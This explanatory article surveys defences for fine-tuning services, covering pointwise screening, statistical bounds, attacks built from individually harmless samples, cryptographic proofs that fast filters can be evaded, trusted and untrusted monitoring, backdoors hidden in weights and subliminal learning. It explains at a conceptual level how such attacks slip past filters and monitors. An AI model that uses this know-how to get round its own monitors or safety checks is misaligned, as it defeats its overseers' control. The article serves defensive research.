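# Defences against fine-tuning attacks beyond checks on single samples

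## Fine-tuning services and how they are defended

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to a particular task or style. Several companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, have sold it as a service. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a version of its model on them, and the customer then sends questions to that version over the internet. The company's original model is called the base model, and the version trained on the customer's examples is called the tuned model.

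A fine-tuning service also lets customers change how a model responds to dangerous requests. Developers train models to refuse help with, say, building a bomb, but further training can weaken or remove that refusal. A fine-tuning attack uses fine-tuning to obtain harmful help that the base model would refuse. Providers guard against such attacks mostly by screening the training examples and, later, the model's answers, one item at a time. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed that such screening has a limit that better filters do not remove, and they asked other researchers for defences that address it.

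### From upload to hosted model

The customer uploads a text file, picks a base model and starts a job. Each line of the file holds an example prompt and the answer the model should give. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50, according to its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. Google accepts up to 10 million text examples for some of its Gemini models. In one of OpenAI's sample jobs, the file has ten questions about the weather in ten American cities, each paired with the correct call to a weather program. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, goes through them ten times in about 15 minutes. The service then returns a name for the tuned model, which the customer uses in ordinary requests. The weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, stay on the provider's machines.

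OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service and will accept no new jobs from 6 January 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI models and several open models through its Foundry platform. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* explains that customers can set the number of passes over the data (epochs), the number of examples per update (the batch size) and a multiplier on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. They can deploy any of the last three checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model saved after each epoch. With OpenAI models, they can also fine-tune a tuned model again, so the final model may have been trained on several datasets uploaded weeks apart.

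The method that Microsoft recommends for most purposes is supervised fine-tuning. Write the dataset as n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is a prompt and yᵢ the desired answer. A language model with weights θ produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. Training looks for weights that make this quantity, the loss, small:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t})$$

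Here y_{i,t} is the t-th token of the i-th answer, which the model predicts from the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to the uploaded answers, and each training step adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Because all the examples affect the same weights, what the model learns depends on the examples together.

Fine-tuning services rarely adjust all of a model's weights. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the tuned model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1%. This lowers the provider's costs, but tuning is still not safe, because a small correction is enough to change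 whether a model refuses.

### Why fine-tuning can undo safety training

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on human judgements of its answers, after the main training on a very large body of text. A customer's job later modifies the same weights that this behaviour depends on, and the loss above does not reward the model for continuing to refuse. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to training that serves the customer's task and does nothing explicit to maintain safety.

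The best-known early demonstration dates from October 2023, when the models available were of the GPT-3.5 Turbo generation. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning undid safety training, and that ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened it, though to a lesser extent. According to the summary in *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), the deliberate attacks in that work reached success rates above 90% with as few as 10 examples, did their damage within the first few training steps, and left the models with their general abilities, without which they would be of little use to an attacker.

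Those models are now outdated, but the accidental effect has persisted in later ones. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers trained three open models for one epoch on Dolly, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and then gave them harmful requests with no further trick. They graded each answer from 0 to 1 by how much harmful help it gave. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.30, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 0.22 and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 0.20, all substantially higher than before the training. The learning rate was fairly high, so a lower one might do less damage, and the models are much smaller than those that leading providers host. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran their own tests for a survey of the field, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. They also found that purely harmless examples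 can compromise safety, and that the strength of deliberate attacks varied greatly between models.

A tuned model that answers harmful questions is a problem for the provider whatever the cause, but it is weak evidence that the customer meant harm.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations researchers have offered for why refusals are so fragile. One is that safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that has learned to begin differently continues into the harmful content. Another is that refusal depends on a small share of the weights. A third is that the original training data far outweighs the safety data, so the model moves back towards its earlier behaviour once training resumes. A fourth is that safe models occupy a "basin" in the space of possible weights, and training on a customer's task pushes them out of it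 when the best weights for the task lie elsewhere. These explanations are compatible and suggest different remedies.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) draws on earlier work to distinguish a model's recognition that a request is harmful from its refusal to answer, and notes that the recognition may remain inside the model after it stops refusing. If so, a provider with access to the model's internal activity could still find signs of harm that no longer show in its answers.

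### What the attacker controls and what the provider controls

A threat model describes what an attacker can do, knows and wants. Davies and colleagues use one in which the attacker writes an entire dataset of conversations and uploads it, the provider trains the model to behave like the assistant in those conversations, and the attacker then questions the tuned model through the provider's interface. The attacker wants to misuse the model to get help with illegal tasks. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* also gives the attacker control over training settings such as the learning rate.

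The provider controls the rest of the process. It has the full dataset before training begins, runs the training, and handles every later question and answer. It also keeps the weights. Microsoft, for instance, does not let customers of its serverless deployments download a tuned model. The provider can therefore refuse a job, alter the training, examine the tuned model or switch it off. Its main constraint is commercial. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* describes the defender's task as catching as many harmful prompts or datasets as possible while keeping the service useful to legitimate customers.

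Privacy promises further limit what the provider can see. In *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft promises not to store training data in connection with its safety evaluations and to keep only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. Any defence that requires a provider to compare today's dataset with last month's would need different terms.

Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access an attacker can have: adding bad examples to someone else's training data, reading and editing the weights directly, publishing a tampered-with add-on for others to install, and using a fine-tuning service from outside. A customer whose data a stranger has poisoned has good reason to help the provider find the problem, but a malicious customer wants to hide it and chooses each example knowing that the provider will look at it.

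With open weights, by contrast, a developer publishes the model as a file that anyone can download, and an attacker can train it on rented machines with any data. The developer cannot screen the training examples, filter the model's answers, see failed attempts or recall the file, so any protection must already be in the weights at release. Some models offered through hosted services also have open weights. Microsoft's list of models for fine-tuning includes Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, and a customer whose job fails a safety check on one of these could download the same model and train it elsewhere. Checks on a hosted service therefore matter most for models whose weights are closed.

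### The usual safeguards

The first safeguard is a check on the dataset before training. According to Davies and colleagues, OpenAI rejects datasets in which too many examples violate its usage rules. Microsoft checks uploads for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and the job fails if it detects such content above a set severity. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025), a customer, complained about a failed job and posted the error message, which named violence as the harm type and gave line numbers for samples of the harmful lines. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier and considered the flagged lines essential to it, so the check had stopped what looks like legitimate work.

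This kind of screening is pointwise, even though the provider accepts or rejects the dataset as a whole. Suppose c(z) is 1 if the filter flags example z and 0 otherwise. The provider rejects the upload when the sum of c(z) over all examples exceeds some threshold. Each term depends on only one example, so two examples that are harmful only in combination add nothing to the total.

Providers test the tuned model after training, before the customer can use it. OpenAI assesses each tuned model in 13 categories, from harassment and hate to advice on illicit acts, and blocks deployment if too many of the evaluated examples in a category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and grades the answers for the same four types of harm as in its data check. Customers cannot change the thresholds. This safeguard is a model-level check, meaning that it judges the tuned model itself,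 and unlike in data screening, the provider picks the questions. However, each answer is still graded pointwise, and the test can only find behaviour that its questions bring out. An attacker needs the model to misbehave on the attacker's own questions, which may look nothing like the provider's.

Once the model is in use, providers can filter its prompts and answers. Microsoft evaluates both in real time, for base and fine-tuned models alike, and blocks content that exceeds the configured thresholds. Such filters do not change the model. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes the company's own filters as a barrier against harmful output that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. If fine-tuning has removed the model's refusals, only the filter can stop a harmful answer from reaching the customer. Davies and colleagues class filters that judge one conversation at a time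 as pointwise, and they count these filters and the screening of single training examples among the most common defences.

Microsoft also runs abuse monitoring, which looks for recurring content or behaviour, so it does more than check each prompt or answer on its own. It can send a sample of a customer's prompts and answers to automated or human review. Microsoft lets some customers opt out of the data storage and human review, although automated review may continue.

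### Pointwise checks, fundamental defences and where they act

A pointwise check judges one training example or one exchange at a time, without using information from the others. The term depends only on what information the check uses, so even a very capable model that analyses each example carefully is a pointwise check if it retains nothing from earlier examples. A dataset-level check judges a training set as a whole.

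A defence is "fundamental" if there is an argument that it protects against every attack within a stated class, including attacks that nobody has yet tried. The argument can be a mathematical proof or reasoning from explicit assumptions about what the attacker can do. Most defences rest instead on trials, in which their designers run known attacks and count how many fail.

Whether a defence is pointwise is independent of whether it is fundamental. A filter that rejects exact copies of any text on a blacklist is pointwise, and it is also fundamental for the tiny class of attacks that upload such copies. A statistical test on whole datasets is not pointwise, but its track record is the only evidence for it unless someone can say which attacks it is bound to catch. The breadth of the class of attacks therefore matters as much as the argument that the defence catches them, and a useful class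 has to include what a malicious customer with full control of the dataset would actually do.

A fine-tuning job offers five places for a defence to act.

| Place | What the provider can examine or change | Example of a defence that goes beyond single items |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | All the uploaded examples together, before training | Compare the statistics of the whole set with those of ordinary sets |
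| Training run | The updates to the weights | Limit how far, or in which directions, the weights can move |
| Tuned model | Its behaviour, weights and internal activity | Question it widely, or compare its internals with the base model's |
| Base model | The weights before any customer arrives | Train it so that later harmful fine-tuning fails or ruins the model (tamper resistance) |
| Account | The customer's identity and record of jobs and questions | Verify who the customer is, and look for patterns over months of use |

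## What checks on single samples can and cannot detect

A pointwise check works well when harmful examples look different from harmless ones. Bomb-making instructions stand out in a file of weather questions, and even a modest classifier will flag most of them. But a dataset can be harmful as a whole even when each example in it could just as well have come from an honest customer. A better classifier does not help then, because no single example contains evidence of an attack. This limit is statistical and is not specific to language models.

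### A faked record of coin flips

Suppose an inspector has to tell honest records of n fair coin flips from faked ones. A dishonest recorder picks heads or tails at random for the first entry and then alternates.

An inspector who sees only one entry cannot tell a faked record from an honest one. The faked record alternates between heads and tails from a random starting side, so each entry is heads with probability one half, as in an honest record. A rule such as "flag heads" therefore flags both equally often. Two neighbouring entries help, because they always differ in a faked record but differ only half the time in an honest one.

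The total variation distance puts a number on this. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With P for the distribution of honest records and Q for that of faked ones, it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{A}\,|Q(A)-P(A)|=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x}|Q(x)-P(x)|$$

where A can be any set of possible records and x runs through the individual records. A check amounts to a choice of which records to flag. If it flags the set A, its detection rate (the share of faked records that it flags) is Q(A), and its false positive rate (the share of honest records that it flags) is P(A). Therefore

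$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false positive rate}=Q(A)-P(A)\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

No check can beat this bound, however much computing power it uses. The best possible check reaches the bound by flagging exactly the records that are more probable under Q than under P.

For the coin, the distance is easy to work out. An honest recorder produces each of the 2ⁿ possible records with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A dishonest one produces only the two alternating records, each with probability ½. Those two records contribute 2 × (½ − 2⁻ⁿ) = 1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ to the sum. The remaining 2ⁿ − 2 records have probability 2⁻ⁿ under P and zero under Q, so they contribute 1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ as well. Half of the total is

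$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=1-2^{\,1-n}$$

This gives 0 for one flip, 0.5 for two and 0.998 for ten. With ten flips, an inspector who flags the two alternating records catches every fake and wrongly flags 2 in 1,024 honest records.

Counting flags over a whole dataset, as providers do, does not solve the inspector's problem. Suppose a check flags every head and rejects a ten-flip record with more than five flags. It rejects about 38% of honest records and none of the faked ones, because the faked records alternate between heads and tails and so always have exactly five heads. The inspector could instead reject records with exactly five heads, which would reject every fake and about 25% of honest records. But that rule tests whether the whole record is too regular, so it is already a simple dataset-level check.

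In a fine-tuning service, P is the distribution of single examples from ordinary customers, and Q is the distribution of single examples from an attacker. If the distance between P and Q is 0.05, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary examples can flag at most 6% of the attacker's. To catch more, it has to flag more ordinary examples too. Ordinary customers upload very varied material, which makes it easier for an attacker to submit examples that resemble theirs.

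### Harmful use of harmless samples

In tests on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, Davies and colleagues found that a customer can get harmful help even when every training example and every later exchange is harmless and ordinary on its own. They count an example or exchange as harmless if both the customer and the model keep to the provider's usage policies, and as ordinary if the base model would have been reasonably likely to give the same answer.

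Samples in earlier fine-tuning attacks often looked strange even when a filter could not tell that they were harmful, so a more capable monitor could flag them as suspicious. Attackers and providers could therefore expect to keep outdoing each other. But a more capable monitor helps little when a sample contains nothing wrong or unusual. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), a later paper on defences, starts from the position that content filters on individual data points are insufficient against datasets made of such samples.

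The evidence is a working demonstration, and it is less exact than the coin example, in which single entries from honest and faked records have identical distributions. Davies and colleagues require only that each answer be likely enough under the base model, so a small statistical difference between their samples and normal ones may remain. A provider would have to pool many samples to use this difference.

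The result also depends on Davies and colleagues' assumptions that a model's ordinary answers vary and that providers permit requests to translate, summarise or classify harmful text, as OpenAI's published rules did. People have good reasons to make such requests. A provider could refuse every prompt that contains harmful text, but it would then turn away content moderators and anyone else who works with such material. Ayala's classifier job, for example, failed Microsoft's data check because of violent lines. When Davies and colleagues banned harmful text only from the training data, the attack still worked, though somewhat less well.

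All the experiments used multiple-choice questions with four options, so each answer carried at most two bits of information, far less than a page of instructions. The paper outlines an extension to free-form answers but does not test it. In most of the tests, the attacker could also train on similar questions with known answers, which someone looking for unknown information might lack. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now old.

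Davies and colleagues do not think their attack is the most practical one, and they judged that publishing it would not raise the risk of fine-tuning attacks in the short term. An attacker who only wants results will probably try something simpler. But the work shows that a provider cannot promise safety based on pointwise checks alone, even if those checks stop every attack now in use.

### The defences they asked for

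Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) end the abstract of the NeurIPS version of *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* by suggesting that research should focus on "multi-point defences", which examine several samples together.

The earlier version lists other possible defences. Before offering fine-tuning to customers, a developer can train the base model in ways that make malicious fine-tuning harder. During fine-tuning, the provider can mix harmless examples into the customer's training data. Afterwards, it can test the tuned model on questions the provider has chosen. While the model is in use, the provider can run activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity. It can also ask the tuned model whether an input is harmful.

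*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* gives an overlapping list and distinguishes two ways to monitor a model in use. In trusted monitoring, an unmodified model inspects the tuned model's inputs and outputs. In untrusted monitoring, the tuned model inspects its own inputs and outputs, although the customer's training may have affected its judgement.

Probes and self-assessment judge one exchange at a time, but they can still get past the pointwise limit because that limit depends on what information a check uses. A text filter uses only the words of the exchange, whereas a probe uses activations, which depend on the tuned weights and therefore on all the training examples together. The same text can produce different activations in two models, so the total variation distance between activations can be large even where the distance between texts is zero.

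Davies and colleagues did not test these candidates against their own attack. They looked briefly at checks over several samples and found that an attacker can make such checks harder with little loss in the tuned model's performance. Large datasets are also hard to check this way, because 10,000 examples contain about 50 million pairs, and a pattern may become visible only in much larger groups. Once the model is in use, a customer can also spread the relevant exchanges among many unrelated ones.

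Fine-tuning attacks that spread harm across many harmless-looking samples can be classed with what safety researchers call diffuse threats, in which many individually harmless steps lead to an unacceptable result. Another example is a large codebase to which someone adds many subtle weaknesses that cause a security failure only in combination. To detect such threats, a defender needs expensive audits and must accept some false alarms. Tests on whole datasets have both of these problems.

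### Filters that compute less than the model

The coin-flip bound holds even for an inspector with unlimited computing power. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025; revised version at ICLR 2026), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied a different limit, which arises because filters have less computing power than the models they guard. In their setting, harmful and harmless prompts do differ, but finding the difference takes longer than the filter can run.

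Their main theorem rests on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set number of steps, t, and extra processors do not help. In the best-known version, the solver must find the remainder when r raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by N, the product of two secret primes.

If the primes are 5 and 11, then N = 55. With r = 2 and t = 10, someone who knows only N has to start from 2 and square ten times in a row, keeping the remainder after dividing by 55 each time: 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16. The puzzle's creator knows the primes, so they can first reduce the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 24, its remainder when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, and then compute 2²⁴, which also leaves 16 when divided by 55. With very large primes and t in the billions, this shortcut is still fast, but repeated squaring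 is slow. Nobody has proved that solvers lack a shortcut of their own, but decades of experience in cryptography support that assumption.

The theorem has two other conditions. First, the filter has no access to the model's weights when it judges a prompt, though its designers may try prompts on the model while training the filter. Second, the filter must accept most innocent prompts, which come from a source G with enough variety.

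Under these conditions, Ball and colleagues proved that there is a second source of prompts, G′, and a model, M′, such that prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful answers, and no filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell prompts from G′ apart from innocent ones. As in the coin example, this means that the filter's detection rate minus its false positive rate shrinks towards zero as the puzzles grow. A filter with unlimited time could solve the puzzles and separate the two sources almost perfectly, so the total variation distance between them is close to one.

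"Much faster" is a strong condition in the formal version. The theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and t a trillion, that would mean, very roughly, filters that take fewer than a million steps. The revised version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap is realistic because filters in use are much smaller than the models behind them. Its example is Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters. But a filter that uses a fixed share of the model's computing power, say 1%, falls outside the theorem, since 1% of t eventually exceeds t^ε as t grows.

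Ball and colleagues' second theorem concerns filters on the model's answers, and it holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model. They construct the model together with a measure of harm. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this measure, and it may take far longer to compute than either can run. They acknowledge that a filter on answers is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem is about answers whose harm emerges only later, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

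That condition fits poorly with ordinary misuse. A customer who wants dangerous instructions has to be able to read them, so uncovering the harm cannot require more computation than anyone can perform. Ball and colleagues note that a shorter puzzle would reduce the computation needed, but the theorem would then rule out only correspondingly faster filters.

They also considered filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, and found a connection with watermarking, the practice of hiding a detectable mark in generated text. If a watermark survives a certain class of edits, then there are harmful prompts that survive any efficient filter that makes only those edits.

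### What the theorems mean for deployed filters

Ball and colleagues proved that there is at least one model for which every sufficiently fast filter on prompts fails, but they did not prove that such filters fail for every model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the work more broadly, as proof that jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) will always exist if safety gets fewer computing resources than capability.

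The model in the proof has an extra routine that looks for a hidden puzzle in each prompt, spends the time needed to solve it and carries out the instruction inside. On almost all innocent prompts, the model behaves like the original model that Ball and colleagues modified. A provider's real model may have no such routine and may ignore the hidden instruction. In that case, the theorem gives no reason to expect the filter to fail.

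In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues call their model's behaviour contrived, but they defend the result with a precedent from cryptography. In 2016, a thief stole more than 60 million dollars from contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain, through a weakness that had once seemed theoretical. In the revised version, they add that an outside body with no access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for all models, so one counterexample defeats it. This is a good argument against relying on external filters as a guarantee, but a provider cannot use it to estimate how often a particular filter will fail on a particular model.

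The revised version of Ball and colleagues' paper reports small experiments in which two open filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, let through 34% and 79% of a collection of known jailbreak prompts, respectively. Errors on this scale are a practical concern, but small classifiers make many mistakes even when no cryptography is involved, so these results are little evidence about the theorem.

Two further theorems in the 2025 version drop the requirement that the filter be faster than the model. In one, the model and the malicious user share a secret key, and in the other, the user knows the model's public key. Given standard assumptions about encryption, no filter with a feasible running time can then recognise the harmful prompts. Both theorems require a model that cooperates with the user, which is implausible for someone else's chatbot but less so in a fine-tuning service, where the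 customer helps to shape the model. Neither theorem shows that a customer could make a model cooperate in this way by uploading examples.

Fine-tuning providers can also use the base model as a trusted monitor, which the theorem on faster filters does not rule out. The base model is as powerful as the tuned one, and the customer has not altered it. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in the model's place. That objection is much weaker for a fine-tuning service, because the customer pays for skills that the base model lacks. However, monitoring with the base model adds computation to every answer and removes only the computational obstacle to detection. If each exchange is statistically ordinary, the base model has no more evidence of an attack than a small filter does.

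Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, and they want auditors to have it. The provider of a hosted model already has this access, but related cryptographic constructions can hide a backdoor in the weights.

### Filters with a limited number of tries

A filter may also query the model several times and choose among its answers. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, asked whether such a filter can reduce harmful answers to zero. They start from the premise that safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible. They call such training support-preserving, meaning that every answer that had a positive probability before training still has one afterwards.

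Their filter can query the model up to q times per prompt and then returns one answer. They state that for every q there is a constant c_q greater than zero such that no filter of this kind can push the share of harmful answers below c_q. To see why, suppose each answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others. All q answers are then harmful with probability p^q, and in that case a filter that must return one of them returns a harmful answer, even if it judges every answer perfectly.

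Such a floor can be very small. With p = 0.3, the same calculation gives about 0.8% for four tries and less than one in 10³³ for 64. There is also no floor if the filter may decline to answer, since it can then avoid all harm by blocking everything, although the service would be useless.

Dutt and colleagues give a floor of the order of d/m for filters whose only information about harm comes from m statistical measurements. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the set of harmful answers can be. The floor approaches zero as m grows. They only sketch the proofs of these results.

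The experiments used both open-weight and hosted models and did not include a fine-tuning attack. A filter sampled 1, 16 or 64 answers to each adversarial prompt and returned the one with the lowest risk score. For Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers fell from 42% with one sample to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For Nemotron-3-Super, with 120 billion parameters, it fell from 24% to 12% and then to 9%. With more elaborate filters, the share also levelled off above zero.

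Dutt and colleagues interpret the levelling off as a harm floor, but the design of the tests could also explain it. On some prompts, nearly all the answers may have been harmful, leaving the filter almost nothing safe to choose. The filter may also have chosen badly, because it scored risk by looking for keywords. The tests also used keywords to decide which answers counted as harmful, so the measured rates are uncertain. Dutt and colleagues accept that their figures are not definitive lower bounds for all safety systems.

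Choosing the best of several answers is an especially poor defence against fine-tuning. Suppose a customer's training has raised the probability of a harmful answer to 0.99. Even a filter that judges perfectly and picks the best of 64 answers will return a harmful one 53% of the time, because the chance that all 64 are harmful is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53. The provider would do better to block harmful answers outright, but the filter would then have to recognise the harm in a single exchange.

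## Testing a training set as a whole

A provider that examines a whole dataset can add up evidence that is too weak to see in any one example. Suppose a program scores every training example. Honest examples average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker's examples average 0.05 with the same spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the total variation distance between the two kinds of example is about 0.02, so a check on single scores does barely better than chance. But the average of 10,000 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the attacker's dataset will average about five standard deviations above the average expected from an honest one.

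To build such a check, the provider chooses which features to measure in each example, such as length, topic or the score above. It also chooses a reference, which is a body of data it treats as normal, and a statistic that measures how far the upload departs from that reference. If the statistic exceeds a chosen threshold, the provider rejects the upload or sends it to a human reviewer. With the average score as the statistic, a threshold of 0.03 would wrongly flag about 1 honest dataset in 740 and miss about 2% of the attacks.

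### Comparing two samples

An average score reveals only one kind of difference between datasets. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed a more general statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=E\,k(x,x')+E\,k(y,y')-2\,E\,k(x,y)$$

Here x and x′ are two independent examples from the reference, y and y′ are two from the upload, and E stands for an average over random draws. The kernel function k measures how similar two examples are. E k(x,x′) is the average similarity within the reference, E k(y,y′) is the average similarity within the upload, and E k(x,y) is the average similarity between one example from each. If both datasets come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the expression is zero. If the upload differs, examples from different datasets are less similar on average than examples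 from the same dataset.

A simple kernel equals 1 if two examples share a topic and 0 otherwise. The reference covers four topics equally, so two of its examples share a topic a quarter of the time. Half of the upload is about billing and half about delivery, so two of its examples share a topic half the time. An example from the upload and one from the reference share a topic a quarter of the time. MMD² is then ¼ + ½ − 2 × ¼ = ¼. An upload that covered the four topics equally would give zero, whatever its examples taught the model about those topics. With a richer type of kernel, called characteristic, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

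The provider has to estimate these averages from limited data, so the statistic is rarely zero even for an honest upload. To set a threshold, the provider can mix the upload with the reference, split the mixture at random many times and compute the statistic for each split. If the upload's original statistic exceeds 99% of these values, the provider can reject it with a false positive rate of about 1%. Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds that require no shuffling and hold for any pair of distributions. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, 10,000 examples on each side and a false positive rate of 1%, one of their formulas gives an MMD threshold of about 0.057. These general thresholds are conservative, so tests that use them miss some differences that a tailored threshold would catch.

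Gretton and colleagues show that the detection rate has no such guarantee at a fixed sample size without assumptions about how the two distributions differ. Suppose someone draws 10,000 examples from the reference distribution and creates a second distribution by sampling uniformly at random from that fixed list. A sample of 100 from the second distribution has a 61% chance of containing no repeats, in which case it looks exactly like 100 fresh draws from the reference. The provider therefore needs some idea of what an attack changes before it can know how much data is enough to detect it.

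### How many examples a test needs

The number of examples the provider needs is known quite precisely for one simple problem. Suppose the features sort each example into one of k categories, and normal data falls into all of them equally often. To distinguish this uniform distribution from any distribution at a total variation distance of at least ε, the provider needs on the order of √k/ε² examples. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), a survey, credits Paninski with proving that no test can succeed with fewer, up to a constant factor.

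With k = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100/0.01 = 10,000 examples. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) proved that simply counting collisions, meaning pairs of examples that fall into the same category, achieves this rate. Two examples from uniform data collide with probability 1/k. For data at distance ε from uniform, the probability is at least (1 + 4ε²)/k, or 4% higher here. Ten thousand examples form about 50 million pairs, so the provider expects about 5,000 collisions from uniform data and at least 5,200 from data at distance ε. The uniform count has a standard deviation of about 71, so the gap is detectable. With 1,000 examples, the expected counts would be about 50 and 52, with a standard deviation of 7, and the test would be nearly useless.

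Testing still needs far fewer examples than estimating the whole distribution. In *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, Canonne (2023) gives the number needed for estimation as on the order of k/ε², which is a million here.

Both figures rise quickly when an attack uses only part of the dataset. If 99% of the examples come from the normal distribution, ε cannot exceed 0.01. √k/ε² is then at least a million, and few customers upload that many examples.

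Raw text has far too many possible values for such a test. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible answers of 50 tokens. No dataset has even the square root of that many examples. Real language uses only a tiny part of this space, but two customers' examples will still almost never be identical, so a test that counts exact matches will find almost none.

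*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) shows how much the choice of features matters. It uses the MMD to compare samples of text from open models with samples from companies that host them, to test whether the companies serve the original model or an altered one. The best kernel counted the positions at which two answers have the same token. Kernels that checked for identical answers needed more data. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test with the best kernel had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a false positive rate of 5%, for alterations that included watermarks and weights stored at lower precision. It was much worse at detecting one mild loss of precision, apparently because the change hardly affected the features it used.

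That weakness is an example of a general rule, the data processing inequality. Canonne states it for total variation distance, where applying the same function to two sources of data can never increase the distance between them. Computing features from the data is one such function. Features can make a difference easier to find with limited data, but they cannot add evidence, and the test cannot detect any difference they discard. If a provider measures only topic and length, an attacker whose examples match normal data on those features will pass, however large the dataset is.

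### Traits that no reader can see in the data

Many natural features describe what a text means, but a dataset can teach a model something that its meaning does not reveal. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their basic experiment. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then asked to continue lists of random-looking numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators. A "student" model trained on the remaining lists may then name cats as its favourite animal, although it has never seen the teacher's instruction.

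Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models whose original training started from different random weights. They also gave a theoretical reason to expect this. Under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher if both began with the same weights. This seemed to mean that only data from a model closely related to the provider's own could carry such a trait.

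Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point greatly helps a bias transfer from teacher to student but is not necessary. They trained small open models on numbers from biased teachers and counted a run as passing if the student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of runs passed, and the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among passing runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both initial weights and the order of their original training data, 19% passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures, 14% passed, with a median rise of 2.5 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training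 that also damaged the student's general language ability.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the most favourable LoRA width when both training and testing used Qwen's default system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). When the test used no system prompt, the same student model named wolves in only 12.9% of answers. Nief and colleagues call the effect an artifact of LoRA because it disappeared when training adjusted all the weights. But Tang and colleagues saw it in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model trained that way, so the explanation does not hold for every model.

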